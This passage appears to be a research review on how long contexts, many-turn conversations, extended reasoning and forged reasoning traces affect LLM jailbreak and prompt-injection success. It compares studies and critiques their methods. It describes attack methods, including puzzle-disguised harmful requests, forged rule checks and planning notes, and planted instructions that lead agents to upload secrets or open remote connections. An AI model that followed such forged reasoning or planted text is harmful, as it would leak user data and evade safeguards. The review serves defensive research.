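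Fewer refusals did not lead to more harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it was of little use for harmful tasks either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals in very long prompts. An agent that has lost track of its task may refuse for that reason alone, in which case the refusal rate is a poor measure of its safety.

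Position also affected competence here. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost their ability to carry out harmful tasks faster when the task came at the beginning, before the padding. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found that the beginning was the best place for an attacker to put the task, including in a test with a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o. The two studies used different filler and different lengths, and I expect a plan of several tool calls to fail sooner than a written answer.

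 Neither result gives a general rule about where a request is most dangerous.

*CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of hacking tasks, includes a small test that uses an agent's real history instead of artificial padding. GPT-5.6 Terra worked through 50 tasks in three phases, from analysing a software flaw to exploiting it. It either started each phase with an empty context or kept everything from the earlier phases. When it kept the history, it correctly complied at the same rate, but its rate of correct refusals was 3.9 percentage points lower. With only 50 tasks, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

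*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as office and finance agents in interactions that averaged 14.7 turns, with a simulated user who adapted to each reply. The rate of unsafe completions, in which the agent did something the scenario's rules forbade, ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. It was 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some agents failed only after several safe steps, but many of the attacks build up to the forbidden action gradually, so these agents may have failed late only because the attack reached that action late. The study did not include short versions of the same scenarios, so the effect of length remains unknown.

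### Conversations of many turns

An attacker can also build up a long context over several turns of conversation. *M2S* (2025) cites success rates above 70% for people who attacked well-defended models this way, compared with single-digit rates for automated attacks with one prompt. Because the multi-turn attacks also used skilled people instead of programs, the extra turns may not explain the whole gap.

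Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five automated many-turn attacks on equal terms. In Crescendo, for example, the attacker starts with harmless questions and steers gradually towards the harmful one. Each attack first ran with its usual settings and its own judge, with up to 50 exchanges per request. Zhang and colleagues then limited every attack to ten exchanges with no fresh starts, and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5 on 159 harmful requests:

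| Attack | Usual settings, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Usual settings, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack drops from first place to third, and most of its apparent success came from extra attempts and a lenient judge. It still succeeds on up to a quarter of the requests. The attacks that remained most effective, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both base each message on the model's last reply.

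The experiments above don't isolate the effect of the number of turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) kept the harmful aim fixed as the conversation continued. A second copy of the same model played a persistent user, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Across three downloadable models and two harmful requests, 85 to 100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the 51st.

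Salmani and Lewis say they can't separate the effects of the conversation's length, the user's repeated demand and the model's earlier concessions, because all three increase together. Later in the conversations, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This points to the accumulated history as a cause, though a mild-sounding follow-up to a harmful answer can still be a request for more harm.

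Using Llama Guard 4 as the judge makes these results somewhat less certain. When Chen and colleagues tested it as a guardrail, its detection rate for unsafe passages in harmless filler fell from 56% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest. If it reads the whole conversation when judging, it could miss unsafe replies late in the conversation, and the real decline would then be steeper than measured. A history full of harmful talk could also lead it to flag harmless replies, which would have the opposite effect.

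Safety can decline similarly in much shorter conversations. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a simulated user stated an intention to self-treat and asked several models for medical guidance in 4,000 three-turn conversations. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26% on the first turn to 63% on the second, then fell to 53% on the third. One extra message adds too little length to explain the rise. The wording of the follow-up mattered a great deal. Among conversations that started safely, 80% turned unsafe on the second turn when the user mentioned what other people do, compared with 22% when the user asked about obtaining the drug.

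A model that has been jailbroken once may also be more likely to comply with further harmful requests. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) jailbroke 15 older models and then asked follow-up questions without any further jailbreak techniques. When the follow-ups were about the harmful answer a model had just given, the models complied with 53 to 65% of them on average, depending on the original attack. Claude 3 Sonnet complied with 10 to 18%. When the follow-ups were unrelated harmful questions, the models also answered some on which the original attack had failed, equal to about 9 to 12% of the whole test set on average. However, Yang and colleagues asked ten of these unrelated follow-ups for every opening question, so some of that gain may come from the extra tries.

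## Experiments that switch reasoning on or make it longer

In most of the experiments with long prompts, the extra text came from outside the model. A reasoning model also writes thousands of words of its own before it answers, and researchers disagree about whether this makes it safer. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues reported that many attacks on OpenAI's o1 models succeed less often as the models think longer. In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that leading models answered nearly every harmful request when they first had to reason at length about a puzzle. Studies comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones also disagree about which are safer.

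### Longer thinking in OpenAI's o1 models

Zaremba and colleagues ran o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, without training them against the attacks or warning them. Most of the tasks had a rule that anyone could check. In several arithmetic tasks, including the multiplication test with the block of text to ignore, the attacker tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. In a browsing task, the model answered a factual question from a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a fixed word.

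For any fixed number of planted arithmetic examples, the attack success rate tended towards zero as the models thought longer. Planted web instructions also stopped working in most settings. The researchers then let the attacker insert optimised numbers into the model in place of words, which no API customer can do. More thinking still helped the models resist on nearly every task, but attacks with enough of these artificial tokens still worked at the highest levels of thinking tested.

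Robustness didn't always improve steadily with more reasoning. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the right answer, the attack failed at very low effort, probably because the model hadn't reasoned enough to follow the attacker's pattern. The attack worked with a little more reasoning and failed again with much more.

On harmful requests, the results depended on what the attacker could change. Zaremba and colleagues first combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored each model on the worst tenth of its replies to each request. Scores rose almost steadily as the models thought longer. They then let an attacking model rewrite each request up to 25 times and learn from its failures. This attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning effort. It often began by removing the harmful intent, turning a request about concealing plans for self-harm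 into a general question about online privacy tools.

A model can answer the privacy question without breaking its rules, but the automatic grader compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a successful attack. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the flat result to this grading. If they're right, the test mostly measured how much harmless information overlaps with harmful information, which more thinking would not change.

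Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest, only about twice as many as at the lowest. Each average comes from only 20 successes, so the middle levels can't be told apart and the size of the overall gain is uncertain. When the researchers replayed successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

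### Open models and visible traces

OpenAI hid the traces of its o1 models, so Zaremba and colleagues counted only final answers. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues tested the same idea on 12 downloadable models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whose traces anyone can read. They enforced a thinking budget with software that closed a trace when it reached the budget and prompted the model for its final answer. If a model began to stop early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

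The prompt-injection test used 500 prompts that each contained a task and some data with an unrelated request hidden in it. In one, the task was to explain an accounting law, and the hidden request was to say what books are made of. The prompt instructed the model to follow only the task. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of hidden requests that QwQ-32B ignored in its answer rose from about 35% to about 75%. In a second test, an attacker tried to extract a secret password from the system prompt, and the rate at which QwQ-32B kept it secret rose from about 60% to 80%.

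The refusal rate for harmful requests again changed little, with Qwen3-8B refusing around 70% of them at every reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that these requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to settle.

They then scored the traces instead of the answers. On the injection test, R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% safe at 100 tokens to under 20% at 16,000. Its score on the password test fell by roughly 60%, and the models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40%. The cumulative-risk bound predicts this pattern.

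Some of the fall is due to the scoring. A 100-token trace has little room for forbidden content. A longer trace can also count as unsafe even when the reply correctly ignores the hidden request.

At a budget of 100 tokens, the software interrupts a model that normally thinks for much longer, and the model may perform worse than one that never started reasoning. Part of the improvement up to 16,000 tokens could therefore come from avoiding this interruption. Because Wu and colleagues' experiment compares long traces with truncated ones, it provides little evidence about whether a reasoning model is safer than an ordinary model.

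They also simulated tool use by telling models they could call tools from inside the trace, and planted instructions meant to trigger a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning avoided the unsafe calls 100% of the time with a 100-token budget and about 87% of the time with 8,000 tokens. Hiding the trace wouldn't prevent these calls. However, none of these models had built-in tool use during reasoning, and a 100-token trace leaves little room for any call.

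### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

Zhao and colleagues suspected the opposite, that long reasoning makes a model less likely to refuse. In a pilot, they gave s1-32B, an open reasoning model, 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. It complied with 27% when they replaced its reasoning with a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for much longer.

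These differences are far too large to be due to chance, yet Wu and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on how 12 models responded to harmful requests. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the pilot's longest condition changed the prompt as well as the length. An instruction to work through a request step by step may itself encourage the model to answer it.

The attack makes a target model reason at length about something harmless. An attacking model writes a difficult logic puzzle and attaches the harmful request as the last part of the task. After each try, it receives feedback on whether the target refused and how long the target reasoned, and it revises the puzzle to get longer reasoning and fewer refusals. In one of the paper's examples, the target reasoned for about six minutes.

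Zhao and colleagues tested this attack on 100 HarmBench requests and compared it with three earlier attacks built for reasoning models. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Target | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

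The attack also succeeded on every request to DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking.

The comparison may favor the new attack. Zhao and colleagues ran the three earlier attacks themselves, and although they followed the original settings, people who develop a new attack usually put more work into it than into its rivals. The repeated revision could also explain part of the success. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, attacked two recent Claude models and found that almost all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a model rewrote its prompt after refusals. Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model.

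The choice of judge raises a more serious doubt. Unless they state otherwise, Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether an attack had succeeded, although it was also one of the targets and their example of a model that can write the puzzles. Nobody knows which way this biases the results, but a judge from another developer, or a sample of human ratings, would have made success rates near 100% more convincing.

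In an example from their appendix, the original request asked how to stop a child labourer from talking to the police. After solving the puzzle, GPT-5 described a loading-bay supervisor who sits in on an inspector's conversation with an apprentice and offers to provide redacted records. The reply never mentions a child or the police. One judge might see it as a usable method for obstructing an investigation, and another as an ordinary company confidentiality policy. Zaremba and colleagues met the same ambiguity with their reworded requests.

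Zhao and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5-mini on 50 requests. The attack succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. The success rate did not consistently rise or fall with effort, and with samples this small each rate has a margin of error of about 12 points.

If long hidden reasoning were the whole explanation, minimal effort should have protected GPT-5-mini. Its 72% suggests that the puzzle works partly as a disguise, whatever the length of the trace. (There is another possibility. In the GPT-5 example, the prompt tells the model to write out its deductions, so the reply itself contains a long harmless passage before the harmful part. A model that skips the hidden reasoning may simply do the same work in the open.)

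### Refusal dilution inside the model

Zhao and colleagues examined Qwen3-14B, whose internal activations anyone can record, to find out why the attack works. They propose that a long harmless trace weakens an internal signal that normally triggers refusal, and they call this refusal dilution.

They first needed a way to measure the signal. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful instructions, averaged them again over harmless ones and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is the refusal direction, *v*. The strength of the signal is then

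*R* = *h* · *v*

which is large when the activations point the same way as the refusal direction. Subtracting *R* times *v* from *h* removes the signal and leaves the rest of the activations alone.

The experiment used the direction from layer 25 of 40, where removing it reduced refusals most. Removing it raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it for harmless instructions cut compliance from 94% to 1%. So in this model, the direction causally affects whether the model refuses.

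Next they measured how *R* varies with the length of the trace. They let the model produce a puzzle trace of 47,000 tokens and made shorter versions, down to 1,000 tokens, by cutting out the middle, so all the versions start and end with the same text. As the trace got longer, *R* at the last token fell for harmful instructions, mainly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. The same happened on a smaller scale in gpt-oss-20b, where memory limited the traces to 8,000 tokens.

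This is good evidence that the signal weakens as puzzle text accumulates. It doesn't show that other kinds of reasoning would have the same effect, because every trace dealt with a puzzle. An equally long trace about whether to answer the request might have preserved the signal or even strengthened it.

The attention measurements cover only traces of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues divided the attention on the harmful part of the prompt by the attention on the puzzle part. This ratio fell by about a sixth, from 0.190 to 0.158, and declined most clearly in layers 15 to 35.

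They interpret this as dilution, but simply adding tokens to a softmax can't explain it. In any one attention head, extra tokens shrink the weights on the harmful words and the puzzle by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. For the ratio to fall, the puzzle's attention scores must rise relative to the request's. That makes sense for a model solving a puzzle, and it suggests that the subject of the trace matters along with its length. Simple dilution would appear in the share of attention on the harmless reasoning, and the researchers' attention maps for ten jailbreaks do show most of the attention there.

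Finally, they picked 60 heads whose attention to the harmful request fell most clearly as length increased. Switching off selected heads weakened the refusal signal more than switching off the same number of random heads. Selected heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than those in later layers.

This shows that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal. But switching off a head removes its whole contribution, so the result doesn't show that a one-sixth drop in relative attention is enough to turn a refusal into an answer. A more direct test would be to increase attention to the request during a long trace and check whether the model starts refusing again. When Chen, Wu and Hu tried something similar on guardrails, they recovered only a small part of the lost detections.

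### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

A simpler approach is to attack a reasoning model and a comparable ordinary model in the same way. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran 35 automated attacks ("probes") on three such pairs. On average, 42.5% of attempts succeeded on the reasoning models and 45.5% on the ordinary ones.

Although that overall difference is small, some of the individual differences are very large. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate for the ordinary model, followed by the rate for the reasoning model.

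| Attack (number of probes) | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak (1) | 4% → 82% | 48% → 26% | 41% → 82% |
| Odd text added to the end of a request (1) | 0% → 47% | 23% → 0% | 0% → 42% |
| Role-play as an AI without rules (17) | 26% → 26% | 60% → 66% | 26% → 31% |
| Codes that can hijack a terminal (2) | 59% → 55% | 34% → 42% | 55% → 62% |
| Prompt injection (6) | 52% → 53% | 82% → 68% | 68% → 54% |
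| Malware requests (4) | 90% → 64% | 75% → 71% | 89% → 62% |
| Web code that can steal data (4) | 37% → 0% | 50% → 1% | 13% → 10% |

Almost half of the probes are variants of one role-play jailbreak, so the overall average depends heavily on the mix of probes in the test set. If each of the seven types counts equally, the order reverses, with 44% for ordinary models and 45% for reasoning models. The most dramatic row also appears to be based on only 27 attempts per model, since all its unrounded rates are multiples of 1/27.

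The pairs also differ in more than reasoning. The ordinary Qwen model is specialized for coding. The ordinary Llama model is from Meta and has 70 billion parameters, while its reasoning counterpart is from NVIDIA and has 49 billion. On the first two attacks, the Llama pair's results went in the opposite direction from the others, and NVIDIA's additional training could explain that as easily as reasoning could.

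Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their ten safety tasks include jailbreak prompts and attacks that tamper with the reasoning. They compared 12 reasoning models with counterparts and found that nine were easier to attack, two were harder and one was equally vulnerable. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed fairly well with human labels.

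Nine of the counterparts are listed as base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. A base model may fail to give a harmful answer because it doesn't give a useful answer to anything. The best comparison is Qwen3-32B, where the researchers switched thinking on and off in the same model. The attack success rate was 56.1% with thinking and 53.8% without. This 2.3-point gap is much smaller than most of the gaps between separate models, which suggests that differences in training largely explain those gaps.

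Both studies include DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, but they disagree about which is safer. Krishna and colleagues found R1 somewhat safer, at 35% to V3's 39%, while Chen, Yang and colleagues found it clearly less safe, at 48% to 37%. The models are nominally the same, so the difference must come from the attacks and the scoring. Reasoning models will look weak if the test set has many attacks on reasoning, and strong if it has many crude requests for malicious code.

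### Thinking on and off in Claude models

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain more comparisons like the one on Qwen3-32B. They cover prompt injection against agents that write code, operate a computer through its screen, or browse the web. The attacks on coding and computer-use agents come from Shade, a tool by the security company Gray Swan that adapts to the model it attacks.

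The first three rows below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and the last from its card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). Each cell gives the share of single attack attempts that succeeded, first with extended thinking and then without it, before Anthropic added further safeguards. Anthropic used new browser attacks for the May card, so rates are best compared within a cell.

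| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.5% / 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.4% / 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0% / 17.4% | 7.1% / 6.2% | 31.5% / 17.8% |

In coding, thinking reduced the attack success rate for every model whose rate was above zero without it. In the browser, it raised the rate for three of the four models. For Opus 4.8, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios with thinking and 60 without, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Thinking made little difference to two other models in the May card, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview did slightly worse with thinking (5.9%) than without it (3.7%).

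It is unclear why the browser results differ. Professional red-teamers found the May attacks while testing Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them on the other models. An attack fitted to one model may happen to work better on another model in one reasoning mode than in the other. A model that reasons more about a web page may also give the planted text more weight, as Wu and colleagues' tool-use test would suggest.

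The number of attempts can also change the direction of the effect. In computer use, Opus 4.8 was slightly more vulnerable to a single attempt with thinking on. When the attacker had 200 attempts, they succeeded in seven of the 14 test cases (50%) with thinking on and nine (64%) with it off, a difference of only two test cases.

Similar figures for other companies' models are hard to find. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.8 card was unusual in separating injection rates by setting. The comparison may also become less informative as models improve, because a test can't show whether thinking helps if every attack fails. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

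### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are sorted by what the model was reasoning about and which text the researchers scored.

| Experiment | Subject of the extra reasoning | What counted | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba and colleagues, arithmetic and web pages | A task with a clear rule | Answer | Attacks fade |
| Zaremba and colleagues, reworded requests | A request near the edge of the rules | Answer | Little change |
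| Wu and colleagues, injection | A task with a clear rule | Answer | Safer |
| Wu and colleagues, injection | The same task | Trace | Less safe |
| Wu and colleagues, harmful requests | The request | Answer | Little change |
| Zhao and colleagues, s1-32B | The request, with a prompt to reason longer | Answer | Less safe |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | A puzzle | Refusal signal | Weaker signal |

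It also matters whether the researchers or the attack make the model think longer. When Zaremba and colleagues raised the effort setting, attacks succeeded less often on average. But among runs at the same setting, the 5% with the most thinking were more likely than the typical run to end in a successful attack, at every setting except the lowest. The researchers describe models stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". The longest runs may also have faced the most confusing attacks, so the extra thinking need not have caused the failures, but a long trace provoked by an attack is still a bad sign.

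An attacker can also push a model to think less. Zaremba and colleagues took a many-shot attack with 64 examples and added a prompt designed to reduce the model's thinking. The prompt sharply cut o1-mini's reasoning and made the attack much more successful, but it worked less well on o1-preview. A provider can watch for unusually short traces, but it can't fully control their length if the model adjusts its thinking to the prompt. The security company Reco says that Claude Fable 5 always uses this kind of adaptive thinking and that users can't switch it off. Everyone who contributes text to such a model's prompt has some influence over how much it thinks.

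The subject of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. In Wu and colleagues' injection test, the prompt stated the rule, and extra tokens gave the model more chances to return to it. In the hijacking attack, the model used the extra tokens on a puzzle. This fits *RAPO*'s account, in which reasoning protects a model only when the reasoning is about safety. But the claim that subject matters more is an inference from experiments with different models and attacks. Testing it properly would require giving one model traces of equal length, some about the puzzle and some about the rule, and counting how often it refuses with each kind.

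A clear rule helps only if the attacker can't turn a forbidden request into one the rule allows. Zaremba and colleagues' models got better at resisting known jailbreaks because the underlying request stayed plainly forbidden. When the attacker could rewrite the request itself, the new version was often one that the models' rules allowed. Hijacking may also benefit from this, since its puzzles can replace the plain words of a request with the vocabulary of workplace procedures.

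Whether longer reasoning is a risk also depends on who can read the trace. Wu and colleagues' lower scores matter most for downloadable models and products that show their full reasoning, and less for a model like Fable 5, which according to Reco never returns its raw trace.

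## Experiments with forged reasoning

Forged reasoning is text that an attacker writes to look like the model's own reasoning trace, then puts in a user message or in a web page that an agent will read. It differs from attacks that lengthen the trace, in which the model still writes the trace itself. Forgeries often work, but researchers disagree about why, particularly about how much depends on the style of the text and how much on the tags around it.

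### H-CoT

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of forgery on OpenAI's o1 in *H-CoT* (February 2025). They distinguish the part of a trace in which a model checks a request against its rules from the part in which it plans the answer. They wrote 50 requests for criminal methods, each presented as teaching material for police officers, other professionals or students. o1 refused 99% of them.

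The researchers first forged a rule check by taking sentences in which o1 had decided to refuse, rewriting them to say that the request complied with policy, and adding them to the prompt. But o1 still refused. They then forged planning notes, which made it look as if the model had already accepted the task and started work. They modelled these notes on the reasoning o1 displayed for harmless questions on related topics. The table compares the notes with SelfCipher, an older jailbreak.

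| Model | Request alone | SelfCipher | Forged planning notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 32.0% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 34.0% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 75.4% | 98.0% |

All three models received notes that imitated o1's, so an attacker needn't imitate each target separately. Kuo and colleagues suggest, as an analogy rather than a proof, that a model can easily check a claim of compliance against its policy, whereas planning notes lead it to start solving the problem before it has checked anything.

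There is a simpler possibility. Notes on how to carry out a task contain part of the answer, and a model may find a half-finished answer easier to continue than to refuse, whoever seems to have written it. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) reports that H-CoT also had high success rates on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These models write no separate reasoning trace, so they can't have mistaken the notes for one. H-CoT still worked on all five OpenAI reasoning models in the same test, and a modified version raised the success rate by 22% on o3 and 16% on o4-mini. (It doesn't work everywhere. Zhao and colleagues got only 11% with H-CoT on Claude Sonnet 4.)

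### CoT Forgery

Ye and colleagues forged the rule check, the part that had failed for Kuo and colleagues. In their attack, CoT Forgery, a second model reads samples of the target's reasoning and writes a passage in the same style. The passage cites an invented rule and concludes that the request is allowed. The attacker sends the passage and the request in a single message, with no retries. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI models handed over a cocaine recipe*, the attack won OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming contest for gpt-oss-20b.

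On StrongREJECT, bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. CoT Forgery succeeded more than 80% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and 17 to 52% of the time on three GPT-5 models, for an average of about 60%. On models from other developers, it succeeded 74% of the time on MiniMax-M2, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 92% on GLM-4.6.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the forgeries and judged the replies. It could have inflated the rates somewhat by accepting vague answers, but that can't explain the whole gap, because it also judged the replies to the bare requests.

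Forged rule checks may have failed on o1 because their style didn't match its actual reasoning. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so Kuo and colleagues were imitating summaries. Ye and colleagues collected samples of the reasoning itself, including some that had leaked into the replies of models with hidden traces. The two studies also targeted different models, so this explanation is a guess.

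In the agent test, a web page contained hidden instructions to upload a file of secrets, and the user's prompt warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. Ordinary hidden instructions succeeded 0 to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b (26%). Adding forged reasoning to the same instructions raised the rate to between 56 and 70% on every model. The judge counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if the upload failed.

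Ye and colleagues then changed the forgeries in two ways to find out what made them work. When they replaced the invented rules with absurd ones, such as making permission depend on the user's clothes, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible rules, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. When they had a model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the target model's habits of style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

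They conclude that models recognise their own reasoning by its style and then follow it without scrutiny. The rewriting experiment alone doesn't establish this. Rewriting the reasoning in normal prose may change more than its style, such as how official the invented rule sounds. A model could also comply more often with text in a certain style without mistaking it for its own reasoning.

### What the role probes measured

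Ye and colleagues built role probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to find out which role the model attributes a passage to. Real conversations make poor training data because user messages both carry the user tag and sound like users, so a probe could learn either signal. The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. The five copies of a passage contain the same words, so a probe can only tell them apart by the effect of the tags. The researchers trained the probes on activations from the passages but not from the tags themselves, and added filler so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

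For each token, the probe turns the activations *h* into a probability for every role:

P(role *r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

Training fits *w* and *b* for each role, and the sum runs over all roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness" and the probability of the user role "Userness".

The researchers tested the probes on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 3% and the replies 5%. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probes had learned only the effect of tags, but they responded to style even when the tags contradicted it.

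The same thing happened with 200 real conversations on each of four open models. User messages inside tool tags kept a Userness of 76 to 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

Position had a similar effect on the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input had a nearly 100% probability of being the system prompt, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens into the input had a 5% probability.

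The probes also help to explain the attack. Forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, more than the model's genuine reasoning (68%). The researchers changed one feature of the forgeries at a time and measured both CoTness and success on gpt-oss-20b:

| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
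| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Rewrite in ordinary prose | 20% | 10% |

(The starting rate of 61% doesn't match the rate of over 80% that the paper gives for the same model in its main test, so the steps are more informative than the levels.)

Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. Half of these forgeries were the originals and half were the rewrites, so much of the trend may reflect the difference between the two. A second experiment is more persuasive. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command, telling an agent to send out a file, into 212 different frames. Some frames stated in plain words who was speaking, some copied the chat formats of other models and some were meaningless. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% where the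 command's Userness was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Userness predicted success even among frames that claimed the same role. In their regression, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

This is still a correlation between an internal signal and behaviour. A frame could raise Userness and separately make the model more obedient. Zhao and colleagues removed the refusal direction from a model, and refusals disappeared. Nobody has reported the equivalent experiment for role, changing the role signal directly without changing the text. The probes also cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

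### Thought injection with and without tags

If only style mattered, adding counterfeit reasoning tags would not help an attacker. In November 2026, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues tested this in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*. They call the attack thought injection.

In the first study, the system prompt contained 150 fictional customer records and a rule against sharing them. The user's message contained a short forged thought, with or without thinking tags, and then asked for the data. An attack succeeded if any complete protected value appeared in the reasoning trace or the reply. Each table cell below covers 100 prompts, each run ten times.

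| Model | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 11.8% | 10.6% |

Tags more than tripled the rate on one model and made no clear difference on another. GLM's developers moved reasoning into a separate channel with their fifth generation of models, yet the GLM model was the most sensitive to tags. Illendula and colleagues can't explain why it was.

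In the second study, which resembles the contract example, an agent had to summarise a business document that contained hidden text. The attacker wanted the agent either to open a remote connection that would let the attacker read secret files, or to add a malicious change to a code repository and publish it. The hidden text was either ordinary instructions, presented as a security exercise, or reasoning that a model had written while doing the malicious task on request. Reviewers read all 1,200 transcripts and counted only attacks that fully succeeded. Each rate is for 50 runs, and the rate with tags comes before the rate without.

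| Target | Hidden text | Remote connection | Change to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Its own reasoning | 42% / 8% | 50% / 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM's reasoning | 20% / 6% | 14% / 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Its own reasoning | 16% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax's reasoning | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Either | Ordinary instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

On MiniMax-M2.5, tags increased success about fivefold. The model's own reasoning also worked better than GLM's, which supports Ye and colleagues' claim about style, but Illendula and colleagues point out that reasoning a model wrote while doing the task contains its plan as well as its style. The plan may explain the advantage, as it may have in H-CoT. Isolating the effect of style would require testing several plans in the same style or one plan in several styles.

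A simple defence would be to delete anything that looks like a reasoning tag from incoming text. On MiniMax-M2.5, this would have stopped about four in five of the successful attacks that used the model's own reasoning. It would not have helped Qwen3.8-Flash-Next or stopped forgeries that rely on style. Illendula and colleagues add that stripping tags can move leaks from the reply to the trace, where a filter that checks only replies will miss them. Their figures support this for Qwen3.8-27B, where leaks that appeared only in the trace rose from about 18 per thousand runs with tags to 33 without them, but not for GLM-5.3-Flash, where they fell from about 19 to 11.

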